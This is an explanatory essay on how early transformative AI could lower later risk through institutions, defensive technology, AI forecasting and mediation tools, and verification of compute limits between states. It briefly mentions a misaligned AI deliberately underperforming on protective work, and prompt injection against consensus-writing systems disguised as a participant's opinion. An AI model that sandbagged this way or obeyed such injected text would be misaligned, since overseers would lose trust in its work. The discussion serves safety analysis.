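# Institutions, defences and coordination built with early transformative AI as protection against later risk

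## How a safe early stage could lower later risk

Transformative AI is AI capable enough to change the economy and the pace of research on the scale of an industrial revolution. Superintelligence is a later stage, in which AI is far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Much of the worry about AI concerns a misaligned superintelligence, one that pursues aims its developers did not intend, possibly by seeking power. Before then, there may be a period of years, or perhaps only months, in which people have the first transformative systems, called "early" transformative AI, and no catastrophe has happened.

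The best-known way to use those systems to make the later stage less dangerous is to have them do alignment research so that their successors are safe, which is a separate subject. The other ways concern the world around the AI: institutions that understand the risk, agreements between states that each side can check, deliberate slowing of development, and technology that reduces the harm from cyberattacks, engineered diseases and mass manipulation. These affect when superintelligence arrives, who builds it and how much damage it could do.

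The early systems don't have to be fully trustworthy for this to work. They might be safe because they have good aims, or because people have left them no workable way to take over. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls these two routes to safety motivation control and option control.

### Carlsmith's model

In *Paths and waystations in AI safety* (2025), Carlsmith uses a single scale of AI capability to describe two things about each developer. The capability frontier is the most capable AI the developer has built, and the safety range is the levels of capability it can handle without losing control. A developer risks losing control when its frontier moves beyond its safety range. Three "security factors" determine whether the frontier stays within that range.

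Safety progress widens the range. It includes alignment research and "hardening", which means making the outside world a harder place for a rogue AI to gain power. Carlsmith's next essay, *AI for AI safety* (2025), lists ways AI labour could help with hardening: finding security holes, formally verifying code, watching for rogue AI activity, detecting manipulation, and speeding up diagnostics and vaccines. The idea is close to differential technology development and "d/acc", two programmes for advancing protective technologies ahead of harmful ones, though Carlsmith's concern is narrower.

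Risk evaluation means being able to tell where the frontier and the edge of the range lie, and where the next step of development would land. Its tools include tests for dangerous capabilities, forecasts, and safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a particular AI system is safe to train or deploy. AIs could run the tests and help to write and criticise the safety cases. Carlsmith thinks forecasting is especially promising, because developers can eventually check forecasts against what happened and use the results to train and grade an AI forecaster.

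Capability restraint means slowing, stopping or steering AI development when safety requires it. A leading developer can do this alone by burning a lead, which means using its time advantage for safety work instead of further capability. Rivals can also restrain themselves by agreement, but then they need verification, a way to check that each party keeps its word. The obvious thing to check is compute, the chips and processing used to train and run AI, often counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). A limit on compute can be undermined by covert projects, which hide AI development from inspectors in breach of the agreement, and by algorithmic progress, which keeps lowering the compute that a given capability needs. Restraint can also create a compute overhang, a stock of chips and methods that would allow very fast progress as soon as restraint ended.

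AI labour might help here by finding deals that both sides prefer to a race, by designing monitoring hardware for chips, or by carrying out inspections that do not expose secrets. Carlsmith's more extreme examples are cyberattacks on dangerous projects and the use of AI in the militaries that enforce a limit, and he calls the military use one of the scariest on his list. He is also unsure how much AI labour alone would add if governments could already pause AI development and lack only the political will.

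"Backdrop capacity" underlies the three factors. It is a catch-all for how well a civilisation works in general, including its wealth, health, science, institutions, public discussion and ability to settle conflicts. Carlsmith expects AI to improve much of this if there is time before superintelligence, but warns that a fast, disruptive transition could degrade it. He doubts that people who care mainly about loss of control should aim at it directly, because its influence is diffuse.

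Carlsmith compares the model to an expedition into a dark cave where patches of slime release poison gas on contact. Safety progress is a lamp that melts the slime, risk evaluation is a flashlight, and capability restraint is the ability to stand still until the way is clear. He acknowledges that picturing a single expedition makes the situation look better than it is, because there are many in the cave. Developers differ in their frontiers and ranges, and a careful one can still lose to a careless one. This explains the interest in protections that reach everyone, such as published safety research, stronger defences in the wider world and enforceable rules.

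The channels can also conflict. Some proposals for restraint rely on states being able to sabotage each other's AI projects by cyberattack. Carlsmith notes that if AI makes everyone's networks secure, such sabotage becomes harder.

### Two feedback loops and the sweet spot

People could work on most of these protections today, but Carlsmith argues that early AI matters because it could speed up the work. In the AI capabilities feedback loop, more capable AI does more of the research that produces still more capable AI. In the extreme case, this loop leads to an intelligence explosion, a rapid acceleration of AI progress. If protective work still moves at human speed by then, the frontier soon leaves the safety range.

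The AI safety feedback loop runs alongside the capabilities loop. People use safe AI labour to strengthen the security factors. Stronger factors let them safely use more capable AI, which does better protective work. Carlsmith wants the safety loop either to outpace the capabilities loop or to restrain it. But a developer that stops advancing its frontier also stops getting better AI labour for protection, so the safety loop stalls too.

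In Carlsmith's "sweet spot", AI is capable enough to radically improve the security factors, if people can get it to do that work, but it cannot disempower humanity given the countermeasures in place. If the world can delay AI development only for a limited time, this is a good time to do it, because an earlier pause would come before AI could help much, and a later one would mean working with systems that could take over. Better countermeasures widen the range of capabilities that falls within the sweet spot, and AI can help build them.

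Carlsmith does not treat this as a rule, because the supply of restraint may not be fixed. An early slowdown could make a later one easier, because governments and companies would have practised coordinating and built some of the mechanisms for it. A plan to race ahead until the danger is close and slow down only at the last moment also invites the suspicion that nobody will slow down.

He also allows that each security factor may have its own sweet spot, and that AI might become useful for coordination at a lower level of capability than alignment research requires. If so, work on protections other than alignment could start first.

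There may be no sweet spot, or the frontier may move through it too fast for the time to be useful. People may also fail to get useful work out of the systems, either because they cannot tell good work from bad or because a misaligned AI deliberately does poor protective work while doing its other jobs well. These last two problems affect some channels more than others. Forecasts can eventually be checked against what happened, but a subtle hole in a treaty-monitoring scheme might go unnoticed until somebody uses it. Carlsmith's other worries include that AI will learn to automate capabilities research well before it can do the protective work, and that companies and governments will not put enough resources into that work.

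The computer scientist Boaz Barak, in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), doubts that AI development will move through distinct stages. Frontier systems can perform at graduate level in one domain and at middle-school level in another, industries adopt them at different rates, and several developers compete. He therefore expects no clear gap before companies deploy powerful agents at scale, and he puts his hopes in many overlapping layers of defence and a lot of infrastructure work. This is an argument against waiting for a clear start to the protective phase, but not against the protections themselves, which look much like the layers he wants.

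### A worked example

A small calculation shows where each protection would act. The numbers are invented, for illustration only. Let the later risk be the product of three chances:

- the chance that someone builds superintelligence before anyone can make it safe (0.6)
- the chance that this superintelligence then seeks power (0.5)
- the chance that the world's defences fail against it (0.9)

| Case | Built too early | Seeks power | Defences fail | Later risk |
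|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.27 |
| Restraint halves the chance of building too early | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.135 |
| Defensive technology improves somewhat | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.24 |
| Both | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.12 |

Verified agreements and deliberate slowing act on the chance of building too early. So do better-informed institutions, mostly, since their job is to notice the danger and stop in time. Defensive technology acts on the chance that defences fail. Having AIs align their successors acts on the chance that the superintelligence seeks power, which stays at 0.5 throughout because that route is outside the question. (In practice the division leaks a little: good alignment research also shortens the wait until someone can build superintelligence safely.)

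Restraint lowers the risk more than defence in the table only because the example changes its factor more. The factors are multiplied, so halving any one of them halves the risk, and defences that failed 45% of the time would also bring it down to 0.135. The example lowers the failure rate of defences only from 0.9 to 0.8 because Carlsmith expects option control alone to fail at some point on the way to superintelligence, after which people depend on the AI's motives. Defences that work well against early systems may be much less effective against later ones.

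The factors also affect each other. Carlsmith worries that one side effect of protective work will be to give developers an excuse to press ahead. Suppose better defences cut the last factor to 0.8, but the reassurance they bring raises the chance of building too early from 0.6 to 0.7. The risk is then 0.28, slightly higher than at the start. The defences reduce the risk only if the chance of building too early stays below 0.675.

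*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) split the risk up in a similar way, setting out the case for concern as six premises. Carlsmith's 2025 model separates the "problem profile", the technical facts that decide how hard alignment is, from the "competence profile", the range of such problems that a civilisation would survive. The total risk is a sum over possible problems, each weighted by its probability. He warns that a single number can therefore mislead. A figure of 0.5 for power-seeking might mean even odds whatever the technical facts are, or near-certain safety if the problem is easy and near-certain danger if it is hard. Most of the value of protections outside alignment comes from the hard case.

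If the true probability of losing control of superintelligence is close to zero, these institutions, defences and coordination add very little protection against that risk. Carlsmith concedes in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* that anyone who finds it silly to worry about losing control will also find it silly to make large sacrifices to prevent it.

### Karnofsky on deploying the first powerful systems

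Holden Karnofsky considered this question before Carlsmith introduced his vocabulary. His *Nearcast-based deployment problem analysis* (2022) describes a hypothetical company, "Magma", that expects to be able to build transformative AI within a year and has between six months and two years before a rival is likely to deploy its own. It also describes a hypothetical international agency that tracks such projects and can censure or shut down the dangerous ones. Magma can cause a catastrophe by moving too fast, but waiting carries what Karnofsky calls "inaction risk", the danger that others will deploy powerful misaligned systems first.

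Karnofsky divides the story into phases. Before Magma has AI that it can safely use against inaction risk, it works on alignment and security and makes deals with competitors to ease the race, while the agency monitors projects and spreads good safety practice. Once Magma is confident that some of its systems are transformative and safe, it deploys them to make a catastrophe caused by someone else less likely. He hopes safe systems will spread widely because people see them as safe, and that they will attract most of the resources and help build their successors, keeping cautious developers ahead. If that fails, the agency might urge governments to suppress dangerous projects by any means necessary, including cyberattacks and the threat of military force.

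In the last phase, the danger from misaligned AI has fallen, and the main risk comes from people. Some may use advanced technology to seize power and cause lock-in, in which a state of affairs, such as a regime or a set of values, becomes practically permanent.

Karnofsky assumed that Magma and the agency are both competent and well-meaning, and that each knows this about the other. He chose these optimistic assumptions to show what might be possible, so the scenario serves as a list of options and gives no evidence that real companies would take them up.

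### One decisive act or many small ones

Karnofsky's plan spreads the work over many actions, but Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought a single drastic one was needed. In *AGI Ruin* (2022) he described a "pivotal" engineering task that a powerful AI would carry out to keep every other AI project from destroying the world. His stock example was burning all GPUs, the chips on which developers train AI. He wrote that he would accept an AI that completed such a task with a less than even chance of killing over a billion people.

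The reasoning applies to every protection in this field. Stopping all other developers takes a great deal of power, so an AI too weak to be dangerous is also too weak to stop them. If some mild measure were enough, people could take it now without AI. On this view, better public debate is welcome but does not stop the next laboratory from building dangerous AI.

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, had objected to plans of this kind in 2022, before *AGI Ruin* appeared. In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* he argued that planning to shut down all rival projects by force harms the institution that plans it. A laboratory known to have such a plan frightens the others into racing for their own version. It also has to hire people willing to violate property and borders, whom its own chief executive would have reason to fear. Critch responded to *AGI Ruin* in a second post that year, *Pivotal outcomes and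 pivotal processes*, keeping the goal of a large change but no longer relying on a single actor to make it. His example was an "AI immune system" consisting of a far more secure internet, with devices that shut down equipment that appears to be running rogue AI. This would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed it, and a pivotal process if many states and companies each installed a part. Critch considered the process safer, though he did not promise that it would succeed.

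Yudkowsky replied in the comments by asking who would run the devices, who would monitor every computer, and what would happen to countries that refused. He said proposals sound less frightening when they stay vague. This is a fair criticism of the example, even though Critch had offered it only as a sketch, because spreading a scheme over many institutions does not remove the need to coerce the holdouts.

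Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, accepted in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) that powerful AI has a good chance of deliberately and irreversibly disempowering humanity, and that there may be no clear warning. But he held that the risk could fall a great deal without any particular act being pivotal. Carlsmith agrees, and calls this a "pivotal act by a thousand cuts". He also objects that talk of "saving the world" treats doom as the default.

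With the invented numbers, ten independent improvements that each remove 5% of the remaining risk would lower it from 0.27 to about 0.16. Yudkowsky would reply that the chance of someone building too early does not shrink in this way. If ten developers could build superintelligence and a protection stops nine, the tenth still builds it, a little later. Small measures therefore need either to reach every developer or to create a delay that somebody uses well. The pace of development also matters. If one developer leaps far ahead of the rest, its choices may settle everything, and it is natural to think in terms of a single act. If several developers advance step by step, many people's smaller contributions can matter.

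### Does the model describe AI, or the debate about AI?

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, criticised the framework in comments on Carlsmith's *AI for AI safety*. He thought its categories sorted the worries people voice about AI fairly well. But he thought social dynamics largely determine which worries people voice, and he saw only a loose connection between those worries and how future systems will behave or fail.

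He then said the safety range could mean either what a company could deploy safely if it did everything right or what it could deploy safely given its actual internal coordination, and that the gap between the two may be very large. He saw no clear reason to treat the frontier and the range as separate quantities, since they are not independent. Every developer also has its own frontier and range, and survival depends on all of them. He asked who evaluates risk, who reads the result, and why that person would act on it. He did accept the distinction between finding out about a risk and doing something about it.

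Carlsmith agreed that his series risked being too anchored in the existing debate, and that it is generally better to describe ways of failing than to list objections. He mostly disagreed with Wentworth's other criticisms. He had already listed the existence of several actors and the many dimensions of capability among the complications he was leaving out. He thought that specifying who evaluates risk would be too much detail for a simple model, and he still found it natural to picture danger rising as the frontier advances while people try to make safety keep pace. He asked Wentworth which substantive considerations he had missed.

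That is a reasonable defence for alignment research inside one company, but it is weaker for the protections discussed here. Nearly all of them concern other developers' frontiers and whether a warning reaches someone with power. In the worked example, an accurate forecast that a developer is about to leave its safety range changes nothing unless the official who reads it can stop the training run or persuade the developer to stop it.

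## AI in government forecasting, oversight and negotiation

An official who can stop a training run still has to notice the danger in time, choose a response, and often persuade other companies or governments to go along with it. Developers are building AI tools for each of these tasks, and some already do well in tests. It is much less clear that the institutions overseeing AI will use them.

### Building the tools early

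Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt argue for speeding up the development of some AI tools in *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. These include "epistemic" tools, which help people see what is coming; coordination tools, which help groups reach and keep agreements; and tools aimed at a single risk, such as screening for dangerous pathogens.

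General AI progress determines roughly when a tool becomes possible, but a possible tool may go unbuilt for months because nobody has collected the training data, written a test for it or found anyone willing to use it. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt think outside effort might speed up obviously profitable tools by only weeks or months, but neglected ones by many months or even years. When AI is advancing quickly, that could be enough for a protective tool to arrive before the danger it addresses. For example, if a dangerous capability will arrive in month 12 and the tool that could warn of it in month 14, speeding up the tool by three months would make the warning possible in time. If the tool were due in month 20, the same speed-up would still leave it too late to warn of that danger.

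The two authors name several ways to gain time: building datasets and benchmarks, writing software that lets a model carry out a task in steps, persuading AI companies to spend compute on protective uses, and preparing institutions to adopt the results. A small group can do much of this without anyone's permission, whereas delaying a dangerous capability usually requires agreement. They suggest that perhaps 30% of people working on existential risk should already be focusing on this work.

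### Seeing risks

Forethought's *Design sketches* (2026), on strategic awareness, describes a forecasting tool that takes a question in ordinary language, such as "Will AI soon make cyberattacks much worse?", and turns it into several questions that will have a checkable answer. The tool looks up how often similar things have happened, searches for current information and estimates a probability. It then explains the estimate, including how the checkable questions differ from what the user meant to ask. The tool is most likely to fail on questions with little precedent. Current models are inconsistent in how well their stated confidence matches their accuracy, and they often fail to detect when a question is unfamiliar.

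AI systems have improved very quickly at forecasting ordinary questions. In February 2026 Metaculus (2026), a forecasting platform, projected that AI could pass its professional forecasters by mid-2027. A tournament it ran between January and April suggested the gap was already small. The tournament compared the combined forecasts of ten professionals with those of a team of leading bots on 99 questions, using a score on which zero means equal accuracy. The bots scored −1.25 (95% confidence interval −4.87 to 2.37), up from −20.03 in the previous comparison, in the second quarter of 2025. The professionals still did better on 64% of the questions, and nine of the ten outscored every individual bot, so the near-tie depends partly on combining several bots and on the bots' larger margins on the questions they won.

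In July the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, the people with the best forecasting records, on the institute's benchmark. One, from Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions taken from prediction platforms, which often concern one-off events. But the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and had to extrapolate from those. It planned a new round for autumn 2026.

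On 5 September 2026 an AI won Metaculus's seasonal Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, the winning developer, Jeffrey Liang, spent less than 150 hours and about $2,000 on his bot, and beat four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them. The human entrants were not necessarily the world's best, and the questions covered only about four months. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a forecaster who works with one of the startups compares such results to exhibition matches, but he thinks AI is now close to skilled humans, though he doubted this a year earlier.

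Liang's budget counts against part of Forethought's argument. If one person can build a winning forecaster for the price of a laptop, improving accuracy on short-range questions needs little philanthropic help. Testing forecasters on harder kinds of question and getting public bodies to use them seem more neglected.

AI progress is one of the harder subjects to forecast. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the blogger Scott Alexander reports that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated it year after year. In summer 2026 they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem, one of a famous set of unsolved mathematics problems, within the year. Some experts he spoke to think the errors are correlated and amount to one large miss, which may not recur. Others suspect that the usual method, which starts from historical frequencies and adjusts slightly, works badly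 for AI. If they are right, a safety agency that relies on these tools will get its least reliable forecasts on AI progress, which is the subject it most needs to understand.

An agency also has to know what is happening now. Forethought proposes automating open-source intelligence, the analysis of public material such as financial disclosures, company structures and past statements. For any news story, the system would suggest what the people involved might be trying to achieve and what the story implies about facts they have not disclosed. Generating plausible theories is much easier than telling which is true, and the most important facts about AI development are often private.

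"Reliability tracking", from Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) on collective epistemics, applies similar methods to individual speakers. The system collects a person's or organisation's public statements, dates them, and sorts them into factual claims, predictions and promises. It checks the claims against primary sources, the predictions against events, and the promises against what the speaker later did. It rates each type separately, since someone can be reliable about facts but routinely miss deadlines. A regulator could use it to see how often an AI company had kept its safety commitments.

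Forethought considers rating speakers on their track records more or less feasible already, at a cost of cents to hundreds of dollars per track record. Vague statements are hard to score, and speakers can protect their ratings by saying only boring things or by deleting old predictions. The social problems seem harder. People with poor ratings may sue, attack the tool or set up a rival that gives them better ratings. Forethought mainly proposes publishing the method so that anyone can audit it. That would help with a regulator, but perhaps less with a public that already distrusts the rater.

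### Deciding what to do

Once officials know about a risk, they have to compare responses. In Forethought's sketch of automated scenario planning, a system takes a description of the situation and a proposed measure, identifies the main actors, and simulates what happens next hundreds of times. Language models play the actors, while a "game master" determines the effects of their decisions. The system then summarises the common outcomes and the points where a small change made a large difference. The game master is the weak point because, if it wrongly predicts that companies will obey a new rule, every run will contain the same error, and the agreement between hundreds of runs will look like strong evidence.

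Better forecasting could improve those judgements, but an official choosing between policies needs to know what will happen if the government adopts one of them, and the tournaments mostly don't test such conditional forecasts. Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI on conditional questions about a year before he wrote, and that AI did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones. Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead officials about a policy's effects. Governments tend to adopt emergency rules after something has gone wrong, so a forecaster might rightly expect more accidents in years with such rules even if the rules prevent accidents. To measure whether AI can tell causation from correlation, the institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one decision and see what difference it makes.

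Many policy disputes also involve conflicting values, which no forecast can settle. The best-known attempt to help with these disputes using AI is the Habermas Machine. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) tested it on 5,734 people.

Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age. One language model drafts possible group statements, for example 32. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and a voting rule combines the predicted rankings to choose a winner. Members then criticise the winning statement, and the system drafts and selects again. In a follow-up, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) report that the simulated election contributed more than any other part of the system to producing statements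 that people endorsed.

Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators in 56% of cases, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health. The margin was modest, but the AI took seconds and the mediators took minutes. Groups also became less divided, which did not happen in discussions without a mediator. Tessler's team replicated the main findings with a demographically representative UK sample. The AI's first statements gave majority and minority opinions roughly proportional weight, but after the critiques it tended to give minority opinions too much weight.

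Later experiments have had mixed results. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026), groups of three discussed how to divide real donations, totalling $7,200, among charities. Across two studies with 879 participants, an AI facilitator in the chat did not significantly increase agreement, but it shifted some charities' share of the money by up to 5.5 percentage points. Participants preferred having the facilitator and said it made discussion more inclusive, although measures of participation did not improve. They also reported more trust in the process in the same conditions where the AI steered the result. A government could easily mistake that satisfaction for evidence that a facilitator was neutral.

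Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) got a much better result in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, which used a problem with a correct answer. They gave 138 groups of three a hiring decision. Each member held some facts the others lacked, so the group had to pool them to find the best candidate. An AI that did not know the answer summarised the discussion, prompted quiet members and argued against hasty agreement. All three members chose the right candidate in 15 of 46 groups without AI, 26 of 46 when the AI addressed the whole group, and 26 of 46 when it messaged members privately.

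Some of that gain may come from more agreement rather than better reasoning, because a group counted as correct only if its vote was unanimous, and the AI made unanimity much more likely. Groups using the private version were as accurate as those using the public one, even though the private version did not significantly increase the number of private facts that members shared about the best candidate.

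A meeting about whether a new model is dangerous resembles the hiring task, since one agency may hold intelligence reports and another the test results. A parliamentary dispute about how much economic growth to give up for safety is closer to the charity task, where the AI did not increase agreement but still changed the outcome.

*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) describes Volpe's argument that a system built to maximise consensus may conflict with deliberation. Volpe points out that Habermas saw consensus as a precondition for the right kind of discourse and did not want deliberation organised around reaching it. Security is a more immediate obstacle. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) found that systems for writing consensus statements are vulnerable to prompt injection, in which a participant submits instructions to the model disguised as an opinion.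 *Learning to GUIDE the Group* (2026) tested an AI facilitator with a human-readable rulebook on 894 adults. It warns that such agents could steer decisions and that nobody has validated this one for high-stakes use.

### Bargaining

Negotiators often miss deals that would suit everyone, because time is short and each side hides what it wants. An AI negotiation system could give every party its own delegate, which would read background documents and ask the party about its priorities. A neutral mediator would hear from the delegates in confidence, search through possible packages and propose one that all sides prefer to having no deal. The people in charge would then accept it, reject it or send it back.

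In a hypothetical example, two AI developers disagree about a shared safety test and a release date. Each divides 100 points between the two issues according to how much it cares about each. Developer A puts 80 on the test and 20 on the date, and developer B does the reverse. If they split the difference on both issues, each gets 50 points. If A decides the test and B decides the date, each gets 80. A mediator who knows both sets of priorities can find that trade immediately, but in direct negotiation neither side wants to admit how little it cares about one of the issues.

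The developers also have a reason to mislead the mediator. Suppose A falsely claims to care equally about both issues, and the mediator tries to make the reported benefits equal and as large as possible. A still gets its way on the test, plus about a quarter of what it wants on the date. Its true benefit rises to 85 points, while B's falls to 62. If both developers make the same false claim, the mediator has no reason to trade one issue for the other and may leave them with 50 each. More computing power does not remove this problem. The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that when a buyer and a seller each keep their valuation private, no procedure can in general secure every mutually beneficial trade while also keeping participation voluntary, giving both sides a reason to be honest and avoiding the need for an outside subsidy.

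Mediation experiments are only indirect evidence for using AI in high-stakes negotiation, since their participants had little to gain from lying and no state secrets to protect. An AI delegate must also serve the real interests of the party it represents, rather than tell that party what it likes to hear, and an AI mediator must protect what it learns from theft. High-stakes negotiation therefore seems further off than forecasting. Even a good deal may depend on someone, perhaps AI inspectors, checking that the parties keep it.

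Tools that help people cooperate would also help them collude. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt warn that such tools could help small cliques gain and keep power, and that tools for making binding commitments could start a race to extort others with credible threats. Companies could use a confidential mediator to fix prices, and plotters could use one to find allies for a coup. In AI, a pact between leading developers to slow down for safety might look much like a pact to keep out competitors.

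I would not treat this as a reason to avoid the whole category.

A facilitator is of little use for collusion if every member can read its exchanges. The risk is greatest in confidential bargaining, where the secrecy that makes a deal possible also hides it from everyone it might harm. Requiring the parties to show the final terms to a regulator would limit collusion while keeping their priorities private, provided the regulator has the authority to demand the terms and enough staff to review them.

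### What the overseers can see

The authority differs considerably from place to place. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. It can demand documents and information from a provider. It can also evaluate the model itself if those are not enough or if it is investigating a serious risk across the EU. It can do this through an interface or other technical means, including source code, and can appoint independent experts to help. The Commission can also ask the provider to reduce a risk or withdraw the model, and can fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

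These powers would let an AI reliability tracker compare a provider's public promises with its internal records, and let an AI forecasting system use test results that outsiders never see. But the Act mainly covers models that providers put on the EU market. Regulators may not see a model that a company uses only for its own research, and an intelligence explosion would probably begin with models of that kind.

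Illinois's 2026 law relies on audits. An audit can bring an independent examiner inside a company, but state officials then depend on what the auditor checks and reports.

President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI in September 2026. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord gives officials less to rely on than a law would, because it is voluntary and a company that broke its promise to share a document would face no legal penalty.

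### Who adopts the tools first

Companies may learn to use these tools well before their overseers do. In Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*, a cofounder of the forecasting startup Preseen says hedge funds are the quickest buyers because they can move fast when they see a chance to make money. Another startup, Mantic, has worked for the British government. This is weak evidence of a gap, since it comes from people selling forecasts and one government customer tells us little about the rest. But the incentives also suggest a gap, because a fund that forecasts better earns more within weeks, while an agency may have nothing to show for better forecasts except that an accident didn't happen.

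Price is unlikely to be the main barrier to using AI for simple forecasts. According to the Hindustan Times, a forecast from human superforecasters costs more than $10,000 and takes a week, while one from the AI company FutureSearch costs a few dollars and takes ten minutes. Forethought expects adoption to depend more on whether somebody inside the organisation will stake their reputation on a new tool. It also warns that if accuracy keeps improving with more computing, the richest users will get the most accurate forecasts.

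AI developers have a further advantage over the agencies that oversee them, because they can use their newest models before release and they know their own training results and plans. A regulator with an equally good forecasting system would still have to estimate facts that the company already knows. A government could narrow this gap by requiring developers to report their training results regularly, and it could do so now, before its officials have learned to use any of the tools.

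## Checking limits on AI computing between rival states

A government can order companies on its territory to report their training results, but it has no such power over a rival state. If the United States and China agreed to limit AI development, each would want evidence that the other was complying, since a state that held back alone could fall behind. Each would also want to keep its models, data and military uses of AI secret. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to check an agreement while revealing as little as possible, and most of their designs start from compute.

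### Why chips

AI developers need algorithms, data and compute. Anyone can copy algorithms and data and send them across a border in seconds, but chips are physical objects that an inspector can count, lock in a building or switch off. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues therefore treat compute as the easiest of the three to control. They expect it to stay useful for control even if methods of building AI change, because AI has to run on some kind of hardware.

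Very few companies can make the most advanced chips. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) trace the supply chain in *How to Catch a GPU*. The Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging that joins them to memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce the high-bandwidth memory, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that advanced factories need. Inspectors at a few sites could therefore count new chips before anyone could hide them. Even without inspection powers, the research organisation Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them.

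Counting chips is not enough, because the same chip can be used to serve customers and to train a forbidden model on the same day. It is also unclear which chips to count. Harack and colleagues point out that the most powerful gaming chips are nearly as capable as specialised AI chips, so an agreement would have to include them, limit what they can do or accept a gap in coverage.

### From declaration to search

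Checking would begin with each state declaring its AI chips and their locations. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) prefer tracking chips to tracking data centres. Developers are getting better at spreading one training run over many sites, so a rule that covered only large data centres could miss a run that used several small ones.

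Next, inspectors would check the list. They could visit the declared sites, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. They would also compare the total with production and sales records. Suppose the records show that a state received 2 million chips, but it declares only 1.9 million and can document that another 60,000 broke down. The missing 40,000 would be enough for four hidden sites of 10,000 chips each. Inspectors could also track each new chip from the factory to a monitored building.

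Chips might eventually confirm their own locations. A chip would answer signals from servers in known places, and the delay would show the maximum distance between the chip and each server. The weakness is the secret key the chip uses to sign its answers. Anyone who extracted the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else.

The third task is to find out what the declared chips are doing. In "compute accounting", a data centre keeps a register of its work, and the other side checks the entries and works out whether the unexplained chip-hours would be enough for a violation. If an H100, an Nvidia chip that researchers often use as a unit, performs roughly 1.4 × 10^18 useful operations in an hour of training, then a run of 10^24 operations (FLOP), the lowest training limit among the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, would take about 700,000 chip-hours. A data centre with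 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If the inspectors can account for 95% of them, the remaining 360,000 are too few for the run. But two such data centres, or one over two months, would have enough, so a margin of error that is acceptable at one site can hide a violation across a whole country.

Scher and Thiergart also describe a cruder method that does not require seeing the code. Engineers would divide the chips into groups of, for example, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The slow connections could carry text to and from users, but not the much larger amounts of data that groups must exchange to train a large model together. If doubt remains, inspectors can have the chips switched off and check that they stay off.

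The last task is to search for undeclared sites, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect this to be the first task to fail as the limit gets lower. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs a cooling plant that looks unusually large for its fairly small building. A classifier that the AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer built for satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed every one below. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or hotel, and one with 100 fits in a shipping container. These smaller sites are also hard to pick out in electricity records, because thousands of known data centres and millions of ordinary businesses use similar amounts of power.

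The 10-megawatt figure comes from one piece of open research, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. The figure also assumes that nobody is trying to hide the building. Koopmanschap and Barten think a determined state might conceal 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though the upper end would be difficult.

How much this matters depends on the limit. On the same rough assumption, a hidden site with 10,000 H100s would need almost eight years for a run of 10^27 FLOP, the highest limit in the proposals, but could finish a run of 10^24 FLOP in three days. As algorithms improve, an agreement needs a lower limit, which sites small enough to be hard to find could then exceed.

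### Six layers and their weak points

No single method covers all these tasks well. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, propose six layers of verification for activities that use thousands of chips for several months. They hope each layer could eventually provide evidence of compliance by itself, so that a cheater would have to defeat all six.

| Layer | How it would work | Weak point |
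|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | The chip keeps a protected record of what it runs | States may distrust the chip's suppliers, and insecure chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Devices copy the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | Technical and security problems remain, and the strongest versions need redesigned hardware beside the chip |
| Analog sensors | Meters estimate total computing from signals such as power use, and secure machines re-run some declared work | The methods are unfinished, and re-running work probably requires separate trusted clusters |
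| Whistleblower programmes | Staff can report violations safely and have a reason to do so | Success depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Staff may lie without anyone noticing |
| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, intercepted signals and cyber operations | Other states cannot easily check the evidence, and the methods are adversarial |

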